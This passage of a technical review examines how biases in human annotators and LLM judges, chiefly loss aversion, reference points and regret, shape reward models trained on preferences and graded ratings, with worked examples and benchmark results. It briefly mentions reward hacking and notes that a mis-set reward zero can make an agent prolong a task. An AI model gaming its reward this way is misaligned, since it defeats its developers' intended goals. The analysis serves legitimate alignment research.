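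A judge's scores can also contradict its direct comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that scores on a five-point scale conflicted with comparisons in 23 to 37 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge. They counted a tie by one method and a winner by the other as a conflict. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, reduced the conflict rate to between 15 and 29 per cent.

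Earlier judgments in the same prompt affect ratings of text as well as judgments about money. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen earlier score below 4, the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then scored the text lower on average, by up to 0.71 points. Every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised ratings as much as a low one reduced them.

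A neighbouring text can have the opposite effect. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in one prompt. It accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those after an acceptance. Each proposal may have shifted the reference point for the next, or the model may have been balancing its acceptances and rejections.

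### Consequences for a reward model

A developer who trains a reward model to predict a judge's scores has to care about the distances between them. Suppose a judge rated text as Kimi K2.5 rated money, and that a poor, a decent and an excellent response corresponded to losing £1, winning £1 and winning £10. The fitted functions give these ratings:

| Response | Rated separately | Rated together |
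|---|---|---|
| Poor | −15 | −6 |
| Decent | 18 | 5 |
| Excellent | 29 | 42 |

With separate ratings, moving from a poor response to a decent one adds about 34 points, and moving from decent to excellent adds 11. With joint ratings, the first step adds about 11 points and the second adds 37. A reward model trained on the separate ratings would reward a policy mostly for avoiding poor responses, while one trained on the joint ratings would reward it mostly for producing excellent ones. Most of this difference comes from the curvature, so correcting only the gain-loss asymmetry would leave most of it.

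The responses rank in the same order in both columns, so a developer who converts the ratings into preferences and discards the distances between ratings would get identical training data from either column. In practice, coarse scores produce many ties, and a tied pair gives no preference to learn from.

Scores that cluster near the top of the scale can also create an apparent asymmetry. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored pairs of deliberately strong responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A response better than one rated 9.3 can score at most 0.7 points higher, but a worse one can score up to 8.3 points lower. A reward learned from such scores could fall steeply for responses worse than the typical one and barely rise for better ones. This would look like loss aversion even if the judge weighted gains and losses equally. The problem isn't confined to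 strong pairs, since *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes UltraFeedback's scores as skewed towards the maximum.

The money ratings thus push towards a λ below 1, and the ceiling towards a λ above 1. None of these studies of judges measured how ratings respond to equal improvements and declines from a reference point, so they provide no estimate of λ for text.

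Some evidence suggests that the format of a judge's scores affects the model trained on them. Wang and colleagues used a judge's scores to select preferred and rejected responses, then trained two language models on the pairs. Replacing five-point scores with averaged 100-point scores raised one model's win rate against a standard set of answers from 20.9 to 24.2 per cent, and the other's from 15.1 to 18.8 per cent. GPT-4o decided which answers won, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that language models share. The experiment changed the scale and the averaging together, and it did not involve a value function. The result supports collecting finer scores, which a developer can do without deciding whether the judge is loss-averse.

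## How an annotator's loss aversion would enter a reward model

The fourth premise is that a reward model learns a distorted reward if it doesn't account for the gain-loss asymmetry in people's judgments. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether annotators have this asymmetry when they judge text. If they do, its effect depends on where in the judgment it arises, and a short derivation shows how.

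### From loss-averse choices to a reward

Suppose an annotator, Erin, compares responses to one prompt. Each response has a true quality q, measured from her reference point. She perceives it through a value function with no curvature, so v(q) = q for a gain and v(q) = λq for a loss. If random error then enters as in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(Erin prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(q_A) − v(q_B)))

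The reward model uses the same formula with r(A) − r(B) in the exponent. Given enough comparisons, training makes the two probabilities match for every pair, which requires

r = v(q) + c

The constant c cancels in every comparison and can differ from prompt to prompt, which Ethayarajh and colleagues use in a theorem about KTO. The reward model therefore learns Erin's perceived value, including her loss aversion. It ranks the responses correctly, but a difference in quality below her reference point changes the reward λ times as much as an equal difference above it.

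Take a poor response (q = −1), a decent one (q = 0) and an excellent one (q = +1), and let λ be 2. The learned rewards are −2, 0 and 1, up to a constant. Erin's loss aversion shows in how consistently she rejects the poor response:

| Comparison | Better response wins, λ = 1 | Better response wins, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decent against poor | 73% | 88% |
| Excellent against decent | 73% | 73% |
| Excellent against poor | 88% | 95% |

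Now suppose the starting model gives the three responses equally often, and developers train it with a penalty weight β of 1. The trained policy gives each response in proportion to e^r:

| Response | Share, λ = 1 | Share, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Decent | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Excellent | 66.5% | 70.5% |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a general formula for such cases, which splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, each multiplying the policy by its own factor. Here the true part is q, and the spurious part is −1 for the poor response and zero for the others. Loss aversion therefore multiplies the poor response's share by e^−1, or 0.37, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. The excellent response stays 2.7 times as likely as the decent one.

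Erin's loss aversion raises the policy's average quality from 0.58 to 0.67, because the wider spread of the rewards makes the policy move further from the starting model. Developers could get the same effect by lowering β. It is fairer to compare policies that have moved equally far, as measured by the KL divergence, the usual measure of distance in the penalty. A policy trained on true quality moves as far as Erin's when β is about 0.78. It gives the poor response 5.7 per cent of the time, the decent one 20.6 per cent and the excellent one 73.7 per cent, for an average quality of 0.68. At equal distance, then, loss aversion in this example leads to fewer poor responses, fewer excellent ones and slightly lower average quality (0.67 rather than 0.68).

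Some uses of a reward model avoid even this problem. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so Erin's loss aversion has no effect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general principle in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, and the ambiguity within a group is harmless if every member leads to the same result in the intended use. Best-of-n sampling gives the same result for any two reward functions that rank responses in the same order, but training with a KL penalty generally does not.

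### Two assumptions behind the result

The derivation puts Erin's random error after the value function. She sees the quality of both responses correctly, and wavers over how much she values them. But an annotator who reads quickly may misjudge the quality itself, for example by missing a factual mistake. If all the error is of this kind, she prefers A when

v(q_A + error_A) > v(q_B + error_B)

Because v is an increasing function, this happens exactly when q_A + error_A is larger than q_B + error_B, so the value function doesn't affect the choice. Erin could have a λ of 10 and make the same choices as someone with no loss aversion, and the reward model would recover true quality. Real annotators probably make both kinds of error, so even a large λ might have only a modest effect on comparisons.

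The derivation also applies the value function to overall quality, but loss aversion can cause worse errors if Erin has a separate reference point for each aspect of a response. Suppose response A is 1.5 units above her standard for style and 1 unit below her standard for accuracy, while response B exactly meets both standards. If the two aspects matter equally, A is better by 0.5, and an annotator without loss aversion prefers it 62 per cent of the time. With a λ of 2, the accuracy shortfall counts as −2, so A totals −0.5 and Erin prefers it only 38 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to rank B above A, and best-of-n sampling picks the worse response.

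Whether the order is wrong depends on why Erin gives the error so much weight. She may think good style can't make up for the harm a factual mistake does, in which case accuracy deserves a larger weight. The comparison alone doesn't show whether her choice reflects this belief or loss aversion.

### When the reference point moves

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) note in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* that a reference point can come from past rewards or from expectations, and that the choice can change how players behave in a game. An annotator's reference point could also vary with the prompt. People may be grateful for any sensible answer to an obscure legal question but expect a perfect answer to a simple sum.

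With λ still at 2, the same three responses produce different policies as Erin's standard rises:

| Reference point | Learned rewards | Poor | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the poor response | 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| At the decent response | −2, 0, 1 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| At the excellent response | −4, −2, 0 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

When the reference point is at the poor response, every response counts as a gain or as neutral, so loss aversion has no effect. When it is at the excellent response, λ doubles every difference, which has the same effect as halving β. Policy training would then push the model harder on prompts where people expect a lot. The asymmetry between gains and losses is visible only if the reference point lies between the responses.

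Differences between annotators can also hide loss aversion. Reward learning usually fits one reward to everyone's choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models these combined choices by giving each annotator separate utilities and a separate Bradley-Terry formula, then averaging the resulting probabilities. Suppose Farid's reference point is at the poor response and Grace's is at the excellent one, and both have a λ of 2. Farid prefers the better of two neighbouring responses 73 per cent of the time and Grace 88 per cent, for an average of 81 per cent. For the excellent response against the poor one, their average is 93 per cent.

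No single set of rewards fits these averages exactly, because rewards that give 81 per cent for neighbouring responses imply 94.5 per cent for the extremes. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, about 1.37 apart. The reward model therefore shows no asymmetry, even though both annotators are loss-averse. If there were many annotators with reference points spread across the range, the reward would instead bend gradually, and a developer could easily mistake the bend for diminishing sensitivity.

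Different reference points matter more in single ratings, because different people may rate the two responses. Farid would value the decent response at 1, since it is one unit above his standard. Grace would value the excellent response at 0, since it only meets hers. A developer who turned those ratings into a preference would conclude that the decent response was better. This error would occur even without loss aversion (λ = 1). In a direct comparison, one person judges both responses, so a constant difference between annotators cancels.

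When Erin compares two responses, she may also use each one as the reference point for judging the other. Suppose B is one unit better than A and her loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2. Relative to A, B is a gain worth 1, and relative to B, A is a loss worth −2. If she considers both, the difference between the two values is 3. For a gap of size d, the difference is (1 + λ)d, whichever response is better. Loss aversion then makes her choices more decisive at every gap size and leaves no kink in the reward.

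Erin might instead treat the response she reads first as the status quo. If the second response was one unit better, she would choose it 73 per cent of the time, but if it was one unit worse, she would choose the first 88 per cent of the time. This would bias her choices towards the first response. Developers can average out the bias by randomising the order. A preference for the first response could also have many causes other than loss aversion.

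### Text quality has no unit

In all these examples, the true quality of each response is known by assumption. A developer sees only choices, and the same choices fit many combinations of quality and loss aversion. Erin's rewards of −2, 0 and 1 could arise in any of these ways:

| λ | Quality of the poor response | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

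All the rows give the same probability for any given comparison, so more comparisons would not show which row is correct. If Erin has no loss aversion and the poor response is two units worse than the decent one, a developer who corrects the reward using a λ of 2 will wrongly halve that difference.

An experimenter can measure gains and losses of money in dollars, but text quality has no such unit. A gap of 1 between Bradley-Terry rewards always means a 73 per cent preference, but it is a gap in perceived value, which already includes any loss aversion. The formula also has no fixed zero, so it can't show where on the scale the kink should be. This ambiguity resembles the one caused by unequal thresholds on a rating scale, but it arises even when annotators only say which response they prefer.

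A developer could compare the reward with an outside measure, such as the number of tests a piece of code passes. Suppose the reward rises steeply up to eight tests out of ten and slowly after that. Annotators may be averse to falling short of eight, or the first eight tests may cover the functions people need most. To call this change in slope loss aversion, someone has to decide that each test is worth the same.

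In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much broader version of this problem. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases, including loss aversion. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because a person who sensibly pursues one goal behaves exactly like a person with the opposite goal who always does the worst thing for it, and the second description is hardly more complicated. To rule out the second description, a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't provide.

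Their proof allows any planner. A developer who assumes that annotators try to pick the better response, and differ from the ideal only by a loss-aversion coefficient, rules out the absurd cases. But this assumption doesn't determine the relative size of differences above and below the reference point, which the proposed correction would change.

Developers could test for loss aversion by moving the reference point while keeping the responses the same. They might show half the annotators excellent examples and the other half poor ones, and ask everyone to compare the same two responses. If the reference point is below both responses for the group shown poor examples and above both for the group shown excellent ones, a λ of 2 predicts that a 73 per cent preference in the first group will be 88 per cent in the second. The quality scale can't explain the difference, since the texts are identical.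 Good examples might also teach annotators to notice differences, so the experiment would need pairs that are above everyone's reference point as a control.

### Uncertain outcomes

Prospect theory applies most directly when people choose between actions with uncertain results, such as two plans for a robot. Loss aversion can then reverse the order of the options because a single judgment adds up gains and losses, as it does when a response is good in one way and bad in another. An even chance of gaining 15 or losing 10 is worth 2.5 on average, which is better than nothing, but a person with a λ of 2 and no other distortion would value it at −2.5. Tung and colleagues warn that a learner assuming people choose by average value would get the size of the loss or the gain wrong.

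Roboticists took up this idea before language models became the main use of reward learning. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared two models of human choice. The "noisily rational" model makes an action more likely the higher its expected reward. The "risk-aware" model first transforms the rewards and probabilities using cumulative prospect theory. In one study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light in a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. When the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people chose to stop. The risk-aware model fitted these choices much better than the noisily rational one. When the chance was 95 per cent, stopping had the higher expected reward, and the two models fitted equally well.

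In the other task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable tower earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower, and the ten participants in a laboratory study built it in 75 per cent of trials. When the robot used the risk-aware model, it got in the participants' way less often and they finished sooner.

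These results support modelling people's attitudes to risk, but the cup task provides little evidence about loss aversion. Nobody could lose points, so if people judged outcomes relative to zero, λ did not affect their choices. The curvature of the value function alone could explain the choice. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the value of the 20 points is 14.0 and that of the gamble is 12.0. The 1992 probability weighting would treat the 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent and raise the gamble's value to 15.7, so the full set of 1992 medians wrongly predicts that people choose the gamble. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the parameters to people's choices. They also told people the rewards in dollars or points, whereas a reward learner has to discover them.

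In later simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly modelling an irrational person as noisily rational harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer, as long as the learner knew about them.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how the error in the learned reward grows with the error in the model of the person. They proved that an arbitrarily small modelling error can in the worst case cause a very large error in the reward. But to prove this, they changed the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the modelling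 error. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again.

Their experiments agreed with the more hopeful result. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the task, and also used recorded play from ten real people in a spacecraft-landing game. In each case, a more accurate model of the person gave a more accurate reward. None of these tests involved prospect theory, and all used demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. A bounded error can also still be substantial. In Erin's case, a model without loss aversion is wrong about each comparison by at most 15 percentage points, yet the learned gap between the poor and decent responses is twice its true size.

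Tung and colleagues tested prospect theory in reward learning, using a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. In each scene, they simulated each of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, 50 times with varying pedestrian behaviour. They described each run by five measurements: the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far it made them deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these measurements.

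Simulated teachers then compared actions. One teacher used expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the rewards. The others used cumulative prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or a stronger version in which λ was 3. Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that estimated the prospect-theory parameters together with the reward weights. They scored each learner by how much less valuable its choices in new scenes were than those the teacher would have made.

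Each learner did best with the kind of teacher it assumed. With the prospect-theory teachers, the expected-utility learner stayed well behind the prospect-theory learner even as its training data grew. With the expected-utility teacher, the prospect-theory learner did worse because it had extra parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues tested no human subjects, so the experiment can't show which mismatch is more likely in practice.

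The study by Tung and colleagues also doesn't isolate loss aversion, because the teachers overweight rare events as well and the study did not report separate results for the two distortions. If a collision occurs in one of the 50 runs and counts as the worst loss, the weighting formula with the Tversky-Kahneman setting for losses treats its 2 per cent chance as nearly 8 per cent. This multiplies the collision's influence by almost four, and λ then multiplies it by another 2.25.

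The learner in the simulation could try to separate λ from the reward only because it had measurements in fixed units, which text lacks, and assumed that reward is a weighted sum of them. That assumption ruled out a kink in the reward itself. The neural network in a typical reward model is not restricted in this way, so it could reproduce the kink by giving a larger penalty to bad outcomes. As long as people did not also distort probabilities, an expected-utility learner with such a network could fit their loss-averse choices perfectly, but it would have learned their loss aversion as part of the reward.

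### Annotators who judge by regret

Another account of human feedback also has a reference point but no loss aversion. In much of reward learning for robots and games, people compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. The usual model assumes that they prefer the segment with the larger total reward, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results:

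regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the segment + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from there. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, but the regret is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, where the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

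Knox and colleagues tested the idea with 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared segments of a delivery van's route on a grid after learning what each road surface, obstacle and destination was worth in dollars. They scored each model by its average logarithmic penalty on people's choices, the same penalty that developers use to train reward models, so a lower score is better. The regret model scored 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, while random guessing would score 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57 per cent, against 54 per cent for partial return. The improvement is small, and much of human choice remains unexplained. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal routes more often when data were scarce, though both models led to such routes with larger datasets.

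Later researchers have used the regret model to simulate human preferences, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Knox and colleagues suspected that training or a different interface could change which standard people apply, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores that possibility. If annotators can learn to judge by a chosen standard, developers may be able to set the reference point through instructions instead of estimating it.

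In prospect theory's terms, an annotator who judges by regret uses the best available option as the reference point. Every other option counts as a loss, and there are no gains. A loss-aversion coefficient would therefore multiply every difference equally, as it did when Erin's reference point was the excellent response, and its effect would look the same as less noise.

The two accounts make different predictions about risk. One of Knox and colleagues' proofs uses a choice between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Someone who judges decisions by regret prefers the risky option whenever the possible win exceeds 10, even after seeing it turn out badly. Someone with a λ of 2, who weighs the two chances equally and whose value function has no curvature, takes the risk only if the possible win exceeds 20. Testing a win of 15 would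 therefore distinguish the two accounts. The delivery task could not do this because the van's moves had no random results.

For ordinary comparisons of chatbot replies, modelling preferences by regret or by reward gives the same fitted numbers. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the value of the best possible reply cancels. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the standard method for training language models is the same under either account. The only difference is that, under regret, the learned number measures how far a reply falls short of the best one instead of how good it is.

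The meaning of the learned numbers starts to matter when a developer adds them up over many steps or turns. Comparisons don't determine where the scale's zero lies, and its position can decide whether an agent tries to finish a task or prolong it. If the robot that loses one point per step gained one instead, it would avoid the goal forever, yet under partial return the comparisons between segments of equal length would stay the same. In simulations with small grids, Knox and colleagues found that treating a learned shortfall as an ordinary reward often worked well, but could create an arbitrary preference for ending a task or prolonging it. A prospect-theory model of feedback also needs a zero to define which outcomes are losses, and comparisons don't determine that one either.

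Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the regret account to a setting where it does change the training. They argue that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, therefore takes into account how the rest of the text unfolds. They compared it with KTO on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using about 16,000 preference pairs of text written by other language models. RePO had the higher length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark (36.6 to 34.7 per cent), and KTO had the higher win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark (30.4 to 27.1 per cent). Kim and colleagues did not test either theory against the choices of human annotators, and a method can train a good model even if the psychology behind it is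 wrong.

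## Training on graded ratings, and what the data show

In a plain comparison, Erin's loss aversion showed only in how consistently she rejected the poor response. If she could also mark a response as "slightly better" or "significantly better", each judgment would indicate how far apart she rated the two. Loss aversion mainly changes these distances, so graded comparisons are well suited to detecting it, and a reward model can learn it from them more directly.

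### Four ways to use the grade

In the earlier example of the two replies about the late assignment, the reward model gives the polite one 2.0 and the curt one 0.5, so the gap d is 1.5. The usual Bradley-Terry penalty is −log σ(d), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Here it is 0.20, whatever grade the annotator chose.

Meta's developers brought the grade in when they trained Llama 2 in 2023, by subtracting a fixed margin m from the gap:

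penalty = −log σ(d − m)

Afsharrad and colleagues give the margins as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the penalty instead:

penalty = −m log σ(d)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for the top grade, which their form calls "much better". The effect resembles showing the model the same pair m times. Apple's researchers used soft labels, which treat the grade as a probability p:

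penalty = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

A rating of "slightly better" sets p to 0.75, so the model learns as if 75 of 100 annotators had preferred the polite reply. A rating of "significantly better" sets p to 0.95.

All these numbers are the developers' own choices. Afsharrad and colleagues prefer to learn them. They apply the threshold model of ratings to the gap d, with six thresholds for the seven grades from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better":

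P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

The penalty is −log P(grade), and training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together. Suppose the thresholds are currently ±0.5, ±2 and ±3.5. "Slightly better" then covers gaps from 0.5 to 2 and has a probability of 0.35, while "significantly better" covers gaps above 3.5 and has a probability of 0.12.

| Method | Penalty, "slightly better" | Penalty, "significantly better" | Ideal gap, "slightly better" | Ideal gap, "significantly better" |
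|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.20 | 0.20 | No limit | No limit |
| Fixed margin | 0.47 | 1.70 | No limit | No limit |
| Scaled penalty | 0.20 | 0.60 | No limit | No limit |
| Soft label | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Learned thresholds | 1.04 | 2.13 | 1.25 | No limit |

Margins and scaled penalties always widen the reward gap between two responses, and do so faster for a strong grade. Soft labels and learned thresholds have an ideal gap, where the penalty is lowest, so a verdict of "slightly better" will narrow a gap that is too wide, such as 1.5. Soft labels therefore treat the grade as a measure of how large the gap should be. If Erin marks the decent response "significantly better" than the poor one, and the excellent response "slightly better" than the decent one, training aims for gaps of 2.94 and 1.10. Their ratio looks like a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.7, but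 it depends on the developer's choice of 0.95 and 0.75 as the soft labels for the two grades.

Using the grade helps a little. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 6,766 graded pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher reward. The model trained with the scaled penalty scored 92.7 per cent, while those trained with the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 per cent.

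Fixed numbers also work only if annotators mean the same thing by the same grade. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that annotators from two companies used the grades differently. Those from Scale AI mostly rated one response or the other "better", and few of their verdicts averaged out near a tie. Those from Translated, who judged the prompts in languages other than English, gave verdicts that clustered around a tie. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. A single set of learned thresholds can adapt to one group's habits but can't fit both groups.

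When the model learns the thresholds and already places every gap between the right ones, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the penalty further, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and stop the growth by adding a penalty on large thresholds. The size of the learned rewards therefore depends partly on a setting that the developer tunes, so even with grades, rewards have no natural unit of quality.

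### Symmetric and free thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained two versions of their model. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring the first response mirror those for preferring the second, as in ±0.5, ±2 and ±3.5. In the free version, the model learns all six thresholds independently. The researchers cite loss aversion, negativity bias and framing effects as reasons why annotators' preferences might be asymmetric and the free version might fit better.

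They compared the versions on three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two Nvidia datasets of graded human comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The scores are percentages.

| Training data | Base model | RM-Bench, symmetric | RM-Bench, free | RewardBench, symmetric | RewardBench, free |
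|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.1 | 61.6 | 84.3 | 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 64.7 | 58.0 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 63.7 | 57.3 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 67.6 | 66.6 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 60.1 | 60.8 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 61.5 | 56.3 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

The symmetric version won 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average lead across all 12 was 3.5 points. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric.

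The gap is too large for that explanation. The free version has only three more parameters, which it estimates from thousands of comparisons. If preferences were symmetric, its thresholds should come out nearly symmetric, and the two versions should score about the same. A difference of 7.9 points, as for Zephyr on RewardBench, suggests that the free version trained less well for some other reason. The difference may also be partly luck, because Afsharrad and colleagues used one random seed throughout, and the 12 comparisons involve only six pairs of trained models, each tested twice. They report the free version's scores but not its thresholds, which would have shown any asymmetry directly.

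### Why the test can't detect loss aversion

Even with many seeds, comparing symmetric and free thresholds would not test loss aversion, because the sign of a grade depends only on which position the better response was in. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that annotators might hesitate more before strongly endorsing a response than before strongly criticising one. But an annotator who marks Response 1 as much better than Response 2 does both at once.

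If an annotator ignores position, swapping the two responses reverses the grade without changing its strength. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must then be mirror images. This holds however loss-averse the annotator is. With a λ of 2, Erin perceives a gap of 2 between the decent response and the poor one, and a gap of 1 between the excellent response and the decent one. With the thresholds above, she gives a grade of "better" or stronger 50 per cent of the time for the first pair and 27 per cent for the second, whichever response comes first. Her loss aversion ends up in the rewards, as it did with plain choices.

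If the responses are shown in random order and annotators ignore position, any rating of a pair is as likely as the opposite rating of the same pair in reverse order. The best-fitting thresholds are then symmetric even if the reward model is badly wrong about quality. Fitting free thresholds can therefore reveal a bias towards the first or second position, but not a general tendency to weigh losses more heavily.

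The one exception is that loss aversion makes Erin favour the first response she reads if she treats it as the status quo. The HelpSteer2 annotators leaned slightly the other way, preferring Response 2 in 41.6 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 per cent. Most of the difference came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8 per cent.

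In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference for Response 2: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have remembered the later response better. Annotators also rated each response singly before comparing them, and Response 2 scored higher on helpfulness in 39.3 per cent of tasks, against 33.9 per cent for Response 1. This would be expected if the second responses were better, but a habit of favouring the later response could also affect both judgments. The developers probably did not assign the responses to positions at random, since that would have made the first explanation unlikely.

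For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report an average grade of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is almost perfectly balanced. In coding tasks, however, the average was −0.128, a lean towards the first response. With 8,857 tasks, that is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance, but they again mention uneven placement of the models as a possible cause. The lean is small and in the opposite direction from HelpSteer2's. A model with free thresholds would have had little asymmetry to fit in either dataset.

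Both datasets' developers also collected three to five verdicts on each pair from different annotators, kept the three that agreed most closely, and used their rounded average as the label. They dropped pairs on which those three disagreed by more than two levels. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but if a minority of annotators reacted much more strongly to poor responses than the rest, it would remove many of their verdicts.

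### What benchmark scores miss

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how miscalibrated annotators would affect their model. They moved labels in the HelpSteer2 training data by one level, up or down with equal probability, and retrained the symmetric version. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 for clean data, and the RM-Bench score was 64.7, compared with 65.4. Replacing labels with random ones did far more damage. The RewardBench score fell to 75.7 with half the labels replaced and to 53.2, close to guessing, with all of them replaced.

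They conclude that learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, such as a habit of overstating preferences. But an annotator who overstates would push every label away from a tie, and one who favours the second response would push every label in the same direction. Shifts that go up as often as down imitate neither bias. A one-level shift also never reverses which response is preferred, because "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better".

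The scores hardly moved because both benchmarks count only which response gets the higher reward, so a model can do well on them after learning the distances badly. Neither benchmark could have detected Erin's loss aversion, because it didn't change the order of the responses. The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Moving 75 per cent of the labels gave a RewardBench score of 80.8, lower than moving all of them, so differences of three or four points, about the size of the average advantage of symmetric thresholds, can arise without any clear cause.

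One of Afsharrad and colleagues' comparisons does measure how far apart the rewards are. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the symmetric model misranked 282. In the pairs it misranked, the plain model scored the worse response 3.8 higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the symmetric model. Errors with large margins are harmful in policy training, so the smaller margin could be an advantage of using grades. But the penalty on large thresholds also keeps the symmetric model's rewards small. A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by the typical gap between its rewards.

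### Single ratings as ordered categories

A developer who trains a reward model to predict ratings of single responses from 0 to 4 by minimising the squared error treats every step on the scale as equal. This works well in practice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a model this way on helpfulness ratings, and it scored 93.0 per cent on RewardBench, about the same as their best model trained only on comparisons. Further training on graded comparisons raised its score to 93.7 per cent.

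*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a method, R4, that avoids the assumption of equal steps. A person watches clips of a robot's behaviour and sorts them into categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Each training step takes one clip from every category, adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and ranks the totals. The penalty is the average squared difference between these ranks and the person's categories. If the categories are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. R4 smooths the ranking so that small changes in the predicted rewards change the penalty.

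Kharyal and colleagues prove that the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that order the categories correctly, provided people sort clips without error and the model can represent their true reward. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, fixes the category boundaries in advance and pulls each clip's total reward towards the middle of its category, which can rule out the true reward.

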